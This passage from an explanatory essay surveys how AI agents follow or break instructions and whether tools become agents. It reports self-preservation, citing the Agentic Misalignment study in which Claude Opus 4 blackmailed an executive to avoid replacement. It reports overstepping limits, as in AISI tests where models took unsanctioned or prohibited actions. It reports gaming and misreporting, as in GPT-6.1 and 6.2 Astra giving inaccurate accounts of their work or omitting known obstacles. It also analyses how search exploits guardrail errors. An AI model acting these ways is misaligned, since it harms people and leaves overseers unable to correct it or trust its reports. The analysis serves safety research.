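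It also needs to know whose instructions to follow. An agent that answers email reads thousands of instructions, and most of them aren't meant for it. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages and documents. On OpenAI's automated tests of such attacks, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so about 2 in every 1,000 attempts would succeed instead of 38. When a user tried to override higher-ranking instructions directly, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. Training seems to work well for at least this part of obedience.

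AI companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and these differ in how much they rely on obedience and how much on values. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on obedience. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Text that the model merely comes across has no authority by default. The Model Spec also bars models from adopting additional goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

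Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, relies more on values and judgement than on rules, though it includes a short list of things Claude must never do. It considers the alternative of an AI that cares only about conforming to outside directions. Such an AI would be less likely to put its own values ahead of human oversight. But if it stopped conforming in some situation, it would have no other reason to behave well. Anthropic chose a middle course, in which Claude should have good values but give very high priority to not undermining oversight.

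In practice the two documents are more alike than this suggests, because the Model Spec also contains limits that no user can lift. Anthropic's argument against pure obedience is strongest for a system that sometimes disobeys, and the evidence below suggests that current systems do. Pure obedience also doesn't protect against a malicious person who is entitled to give instructions. But a mistake in a system's values is harder to fix than a mistake in a file. The manager's correction takes effect the next time the agent reads the file, while a change to a constitution mostly has to pass through training first, because companies use these documents to shape the weights.

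### Instructions that are wrong or unclear

An agent may break an instruction because it misread the wording, lost track of the instruction during a long task, or learned something in training that outweighed it. The manager can reword an unclear instruction or repeat a forgotten one, but neither will help much if the cause is something the agent learned in training.

Some agents have done harm because their instructions contained false information. Anthropic traced four incidents to cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. An agent that attacks a real company because somebody told it the company was simulated may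 be following its instructions closely. How far this excuses Claude depends on whether it saw signs that the targets were real.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, involved the same kinds of model. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". The ten runs all came from a single challenge, so they are weak evidence of how often such agents misbehave in general.

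### Losing track of a goal

Long tasks create a different problem, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, exposed them to competing goals and measured how far their behaviour moved from a neutral baseline. They also tested what agents did after pursuing another goal as a means to the assigned one. At the hospital, the manager might tell an agent to clear old bookings so that it can then shorten waits. The agent has drifted if, a month later, it is still deleting bookings and waits are no shorter.

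All the agents tested tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long time and when they were under adversarial pressure. The differences between models were large. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. These models are now old, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later paper that used the same code, still concludes that pressure from the context can undermine agents' goals.

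The 2025 experiments suggest that agents depart from a written goal more because they continue patterns already in their context than because they want something else. They tended to do this more as the context grew longer. A 200-token instruction is only 0.2% of a 100,000-token record, and most of the rest shows the agent behaving in a particular way, so a system first trained to predict text would naturally continue that behavior. The agent might still be able to state its goal if asked.

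If that is the cause, a scaffold can easily fix part of the problem by including the written goal in every call to the model, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design allows. But scaffolds have to shorten long records, and a summary can lose a condition. If "cut waits without delaying urgent cases" becomes "cut waits" in the agent's notes, repeating the notes will only reinforce the mistake, so the original instruction needs to be kept somewhere the agent can't rewrite it.

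### When the agent understands and goes ahead anyway

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them harmless business goals. The models then received information that the company planned to replace them or that its new direction conflicted with their goal. In one scenario, a model could prevent its replacement by blackmailing an executive, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Instructions forbidding such behaviour made it less common but didn't stop it.

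The written goal may have supplied some of the motive. An agent given one main goal has a reason to object when the company adopts a different one. This is instrumental convergence, even though the goal comes from a written instruction. The manager can reduce that risk by assigning tasks that end and by writing in the instruction that she may change her mind. But some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals, so the instruction can't explain all of the blackmail. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to succeed, so the 96% shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary use.

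AISI has tested whether more recent models stay within the limits of a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined in its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes cheated, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

In September AISI published results from simulations that tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people install. No real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed unsanctioned attacks at a rate of 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. The models ran without the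 filters that normally block such activity. Some of the increase may come from greater skill at completing attacks.

AISI then gave Astra new instructions that listed the local systems it could act on and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Misreading doesn't explain these cases well, because the new instructions stated the limits explicitly. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

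Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never asked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At the hospital, that would be like asking to move a nurse's shift, then moving it after getting only the manager's out-of-office message.

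The main caveat, which Help Net Security takes from AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, the 29.2% is too high as an estimate of real behaviour. But that would also mean the model treated its instructions as less binding once it had decided for itself that the situation was fake. Claude's false instructions about a simulation show how badly that could go.

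OpenAI's own test ranks the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model would exceed its limits when a task was very hard or impossible. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without additional safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

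| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of exceeding scope on hard or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's test of completing unsanctioned supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be true. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits in situations like the one that had just embarrassed its developer, without learning to do so in general. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Astra's 99.99% on ranking instructions is also compatible with AISI's results, because an agent can correctly identify whose instructions come first and still find a reason why they don't forbid what it is about to do.

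### Persistence and permission

OpenAI had this problem with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in late September it shelved the planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users.

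Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had made progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Customers want that improvement, but the article says OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

A simple calculation shows why training might set these against each other. Suppose an agent can't finish a task within its limits. If it stops and says so, it earns 0. If it breaks a limit and finishes, it earns 1, unless the grader notices, in which case it earns −1. When the grader notices with probability $p$, breaking the limit earns on average

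$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-1) = 1 - 2p.$$

This is positive whenever the grader misses more than half the violations, so training would favour breaking the limit. It would also favour reports that made the violation harder to notice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but one would expect such training to produce both overstepping and misreporting. It could also make finishing tasks a learned goal strong enough to outweigh a written limit. Developers can counter this by rewarding agents that stop and ask, and by checking what agents did as well as what they reported.

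OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the model is meant for complex professional projects and that, according to OpenAI, its documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar safety. The omissions also matter for the manager, because if an agent tells her that the new rota is in place without mentioning the three nurses it couldn't reach, she won't know that there is anything in the file to correct.

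## Why do tools get turned into agents?

Developers built the agents in those tests to act, but a system designed never to act can also become an agent. As Tallinn warned Karnofsky, turning a good predictor into an agent takes only a short program.

Suppose LawZero succeeds, and the hospital gets an honest predictor with no preference about waiting times. It can estimate how likely a goal is to come about if the hospital takes a certain action. The hospital's programmer writes a loop around it:

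1. List the actions that the booking system allows.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to get the average wait below two hours by the end of the month.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

If $A_t$ is the list of actions, $h_t$ the record so far and $G$ the goal, the loop chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} Q\big(G \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)\big),$$

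where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the hospital takes action $a$.

In the first round, the predictor might give a 40% chance of success to texting patients with minor injuries to come later, and 30% to opening a second triage desk. The loop sends the texts, and patients ignore them. Once this is recorded, the predictor lowers its estimate for more texts to 15%, so the loop opens the desk. If the manager closes the desk, the loop moves on to the next-best action. The goal is in one line of code that anyone can edit, and the predictor still has no goal of its own. But the predictor and the loop together are an agent, because they steer toward short waits and work around obstacles.

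The reasons to resist correction also return. Suppose the manager may switch the loop off on Friday. The predictor estimates a 50% chance of reaching the target if the loop carries on unchanged, and 65% if it first copies itself to another computer. Both estimates may be accurate, but unless something blocks the copying, the loop will copy itself because that option has the higher estimate.

### Adding a safety goal to the loop

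When Wiblin raised this kind of conversion as a criticism of Scientist AI, Bengio agreed it was possible and said he planned to use it. He told 80,000 Hours that he had emphasised non-agentic predictors so much that people had misunderstood the programme. LawZero wants to build a guardrail for other companies' agents, and then an agent of its own.

In his version, the loop asks for the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal *and* a safety goal. If $H$ is the harm to avoid, it scores each action by

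$$Q\big(G \text{ and not } H \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)\big).$$

Bengio and colleagues suggest that $H$ could include, among other harms, the system making people less able to inspect, retrain or shut it down. That should rule out the copying. If copying has a 65% chance of reaching the target but almost always counts as $H$, its combined score is close to zero. The design therefore depends on the predictor recognising harm in whichever actions the loop considers.

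### Why a search finds the predictor's mistakes

A predictor can be accurate enough for single questions and still lead to bad choices in a loop that compares many answers. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 10% chance of success, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 26%. If we add an action with a 20% chance of success, it will get the highest estimate only about one time in eight. With only ten weak actions, it would do so about two times in three. The longer search leads to a worse choice, although the predictor is just as accurate, because picking the highest estimate favours actions that the predictor overrates.

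Mistakes about harm matter more. Suppose the loop considers 10,000 actions, 100 of them are harmful, and the harmful ones happen to be the fastest ways to cut waits. The guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions. If the programmer picked at random from the actions that passed, the chance of picking a harmful one would be about one in 10,000. But the loop picks the most effective action that passed, so it does harm whenever even one harmful action gets through. If the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the probability is

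$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

In this example, nobody has trained anything to defeat the guardrail, but Bengio also worries that a separately trained agent could learn to do so from the guardrail's past refusals. He compares this to how people find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions.

One of his remedies is to block actions when the network's estimate of their risk is uncertain. Suppose the guardrail flags nine in ten of its mistakes as uncertain and blocks those actions too. The chance of harm in the example then falls from 63% to about 10% for one decision, but it is back at 63% over ten such decisions.

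His other remedy, training the agent and its guardrail together, would use one network to estimate both which actions to take and how harmful they would be. A loop could still search for the network's mistakes after training. A shared network may also make related mistakes in both estimates. If it hasn't learned that patients sent home early often get worse, it will overrate how well early discharge works and underrate its harm. Considering fewer actions would help, as it does with quantilizers, but the loop would then miss some of the best ones.

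### What supports the agentic version

Bengio said in the interview that much the same mathematics could show that the agent was safe. In a paper LawZero published three months later, Bengio and colleagues prove their bound only for the Predictor. They leave a safety case for agents built on it, and an explicit estimate of the guardrail's error, to future work. The bound can't simply carry over to agents, because a loop adds another stage of selection by picking actions for their predicted results.

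They do identify some of what an agent would need. Withholding an answer is usually safe, but stopping an agent halfway may not be. If the guardrail blocks the agent while it is moving appointments to a new booking system, some patients' appointments may be in neither system. An agent therefore needs a cautious fallback plan as well as the ability to stop. Its designers could divide the limit on total risk among its actions in advance, or track the total risk as it works.

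Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the parts might fit together. The scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Written rules then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is replaced by a safer one. They would also add independent checks and a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't interfere with it. The design is sensible, but the paper reports no tests of it.

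Other researchers have tested predictive guardrails built from ordinary language models. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the risks of a computer-using agent's actions and uses those predictions to guide the agent's decisions. It achieved over 97.6% safety on every benchmark tested. On one benchmark, it also improved the agent's task performance by 21.4% compared with guardrails that only react to immediate risks. A small model trained on about 1,500 examples was roughly as safe as a much larger one.

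A later study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found less encouraging results in tests of seven models in two environments. Relying more heavily on predictions didn't consistently make the agents safer, and it could reduce the number of tasks they completed while using much more computation. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit must have come from something other than accurate foresight. Perhaps being asked to consider risks made the agents more careful. Agents still broke safety rules even when predictions about the next steps were correct.

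A scaffold with fixed rules should avoid some of these failures, because the code would block a dangerous action regardless of how the agent interpreted the prediction. But Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions about safety got much worse as they extended further into the future, and no rule in the scaffold can fix that. If each step of a forecast is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step forecast is right at every step only 36% of the time. LawZero hopes its training method will produce better forecasts, but these studies didn't test a Scientist AI Predictor.

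### Why users remove the person from the loop

The programmer wrote the loop because the manager wanted shorter waits, not a list of probabilities. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that with most tools, people want the result more than the information the tool gives them. Google Maps users, for example, want to get to their destination without having to drive more than they want good directions.

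His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part gets faster. Suppose the planner takes ten minutes to work out a rota change and the manager takes ten minutes to check it. If the planner becomes 100 times faster, the whole process still takes 10.1 minutes. Removing the manager's check would have made the original process twice as fast, but it would make the new one about 100 times as fast. As the AI system gets faster, her check therefore takes up a larger share of the total time.

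Branwen's best example is a form of chess played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. An overseer can also lose the skill needed to spot errors, like a driver who has followed a navigation system for years. At that point, keeping a person in the loop may not even make the system safer.

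But Amdahl's law also implies that this pressure is weak where approvals take up little of the total time. If they take up 1% of the five years needed to build a hospital wing, removing them saves at most 1% of the time. Chess and share trading reward speed, and a wrong move in chess harms nobody. In a hospital, one serious mistake is much worse than a ten-minute delay for a check. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but he thinks the pressure will always be there.

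### Whether agents also learn better

Branwen's more original argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to examine, how long to think, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run should learn more from the same resources. He also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it does not address safety.

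A system can learn much faster when it chooses its own data. Suppose waits become unacceptable once daily arrivals pass some number, which could be any of 1,024 values. A system that can set each day's arrivals could test the middle of the range, discard half the values and repeat, so it would find the number in ten days. A system that learns from old records might need more than a thousand of them to be as precise. But the first system would probably have to overload the department deliberately on several of those ten days, which is a reason not to let it choose its experiments freely.

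AlphaGo is another of his examples. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself, partly because this led to positions that didn't occur in the human games. Records of expert behaviour in other fields have a similar gap. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records contain little about what happens after one, and a tool trained on them may fail badly outside routine use.

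However, many of the choices on Branwen's list happen entirely inside the computer. A network can select which part of a scan to examine more closely without doing anything to the patient, and a system can play Go against itself. These examples show that good predictors make choices while they compute and learn, but not that they need access to the booking system. The argument is strongest where the only way to learn something is to try it on real people or equipment.

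To solve this last problem, Bengio proposes calculating which experiment would teach the most. Suppose two theories about triage are equally likely, and a possible trial has a 90% chance of showing shorter waits if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. On average, the result would provide about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to settle the question. If both theories predicted the same chance, the trial wouldn't help decide between them. The Predictor can supply these probabilities, and a scaffold can pick an informative experiment that the guardrail considers safe. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that such a scaffold would be an agent. The hospital could avoid using an agent by having its own researchers choose from the ranked list, which would be slower but leave the decision with them.

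He also expects the Predictor to learn practical skills, such as using websites, from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This keeps the Predictor's own results out of its training, but somebody still has to run the agents that produce the records.

### Services instead of one general agent

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed that general capability leads to general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he starts from the research and development that produces AI systems, which developers can automate task by task. Automated development then speeds up further development, until AI services can do nearly any task, including building new services on demand. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

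In this model, the hospital might use one service to forecast arrivals, another to draft rotas and another to translate letters. If the hospital needed to track infections, a development service would build a system for that. Some of the services could be agents, but each would have a limited task, and no single system would have a long-term goal for the hospital. Drexler concludes that a unified, self-modifying agent would offer no compelling value, because the services could already do everything people would want such an agent to do.

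Drexler also answers the argument from speed. People can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every step. The manager could set the rules for bookings once a month and check a sample of the results, while software makes thousands of small changes. He argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. That is plausible for a hospital, where strategy changes slowly, but less so in a war or a market where whoever decides first wins.

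In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo wrote that he thought Drexler's ideas were important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. He agreed that services would probably surpass people at many tasks before any single system surpassed them at everything. But he expected the services to become more integrated until they resembled one goal-directed agent, so he thought Drexler's model described the early stages better than the later, dangerous period. Shah replied that he thought the model was still more realistic than a picture in which a superintelligent agent appears in a society otherwise like that of 2019. But he also doubted that separate services could work as well as a unified agent.

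Someone could also use the services to build a dangerous agent. Drexler includes this among the risks of his own model, along with malicious users and products that people find addictive. His claim that unified agents offer no compelling value is about ordinary customers, so it is much less reassuring about someone who wants to seize power before others can respond.

### What people have built since

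Branwen's commercial forecast has held up well. Lu and Bengio describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. METR's finding that the tasks AI systems can complete are getting exponentially longer also fits the forecast, although it measures what systems can do, not how often people let them do it. LawZero may be the most telling case, because it began with a design whose main attraction was that it wasn't an agent and now plans to build an agent. Wiblin says demand for agents was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to the original design.

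Agents also do everyday jobs. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian news report about a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't. A tool might have found the same flaw, but the man would then have had to decide whether to cancel a stranger's booking.

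Drexler's forecast has been less accurate in one respect, because developers haven't mainly built a separate narrow system for each task. The same general model may translate a letter, write a program and run a booking agent. But people usually give these agents tasks that end, and the scaffolds divide the work among many calls to a model. This is closer to his picture than to a single agent with one lasting goal.

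The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for Ngo's prediction that services would merge. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but hundreds of them joined in one attack. Drexler argued that people could readily prevent collusion among superintelligent oracles, since collusion is fragile and depends on conditions. Conditions at OpenAI favoured collusion, so the breach doesn't refute him, but it shows that dividing work among many agents provides little protection if they can communicate and have the same incentives.

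Tools haven't disappeared. Drivers still use route planners, and mathematicians can use a proof without letting the system that wrote it do anything else. According to Wiblin, hundreds of millions of people consult AI about personal matters such as therapy and politics. In these cases, users often want advice, and there may be nothing for an agent to carry out. Tools seem to last longest where people want to understand something or decide for themselves, while agents are replacing them in work people would rather not do.

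### What it would take to stop at tools

Some people want governments to stop tools from being turned into agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build powerful tools instead, and proposes enforcing this partly through limits on computing power.

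A very capable predictor would already have the generality and intelligence, and the loop described at the start of this section would add the autonomy. Regulators therefore couldn't enforce the rule just by inspecting the predictor, because its weights are the same with or without the loop. They would also have to check how customers use it.

A loop that compares 1,000 actions every minute sends the predictor 1.44 million questions a day, far more than a manager could type. The company that runs the predictor could therefore limit each customer's questions, or investigate accounts whose questions follow the pattern of a loop. But some legitimate forecasting also needs millions of questions, and nobody else would see the traffic if a customer had a private copy of the weights. Governments would then have to control who could obtain the most capable weights, or the computers needed to run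 them.

A rule that a person must approve every action would be easy to evade. A company could pay a clerk to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds. The law would need to specify how much time and information the clerk must have, and who is liable when an approved action does harm. Inspectors would also need reliable records of what the system proposed and what happened next. The one-way monitoring that Lu and Bengio propose could provide those records, if regulators could make companies install it.

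Any country that enforced such rules alone would worry about falling behind. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed a treaty under which countries would agree to develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate one another, and share its benefits. They would verify compliance rather than rely on trust. He isn't asking countries to build only tools, and he thinks regulation would be much easier if developers had a safe way to build competent agents, because companies and governments would have less to lose by complying.

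That is a reasonable argument for funding Bengio's research, but the method doesn't exist yet. By his account, the agentic version would need a network about as large as the best current ones, which would cost billions of dollars to train from scratch. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Even a working version would need enforcement because, as he pointed out, somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.
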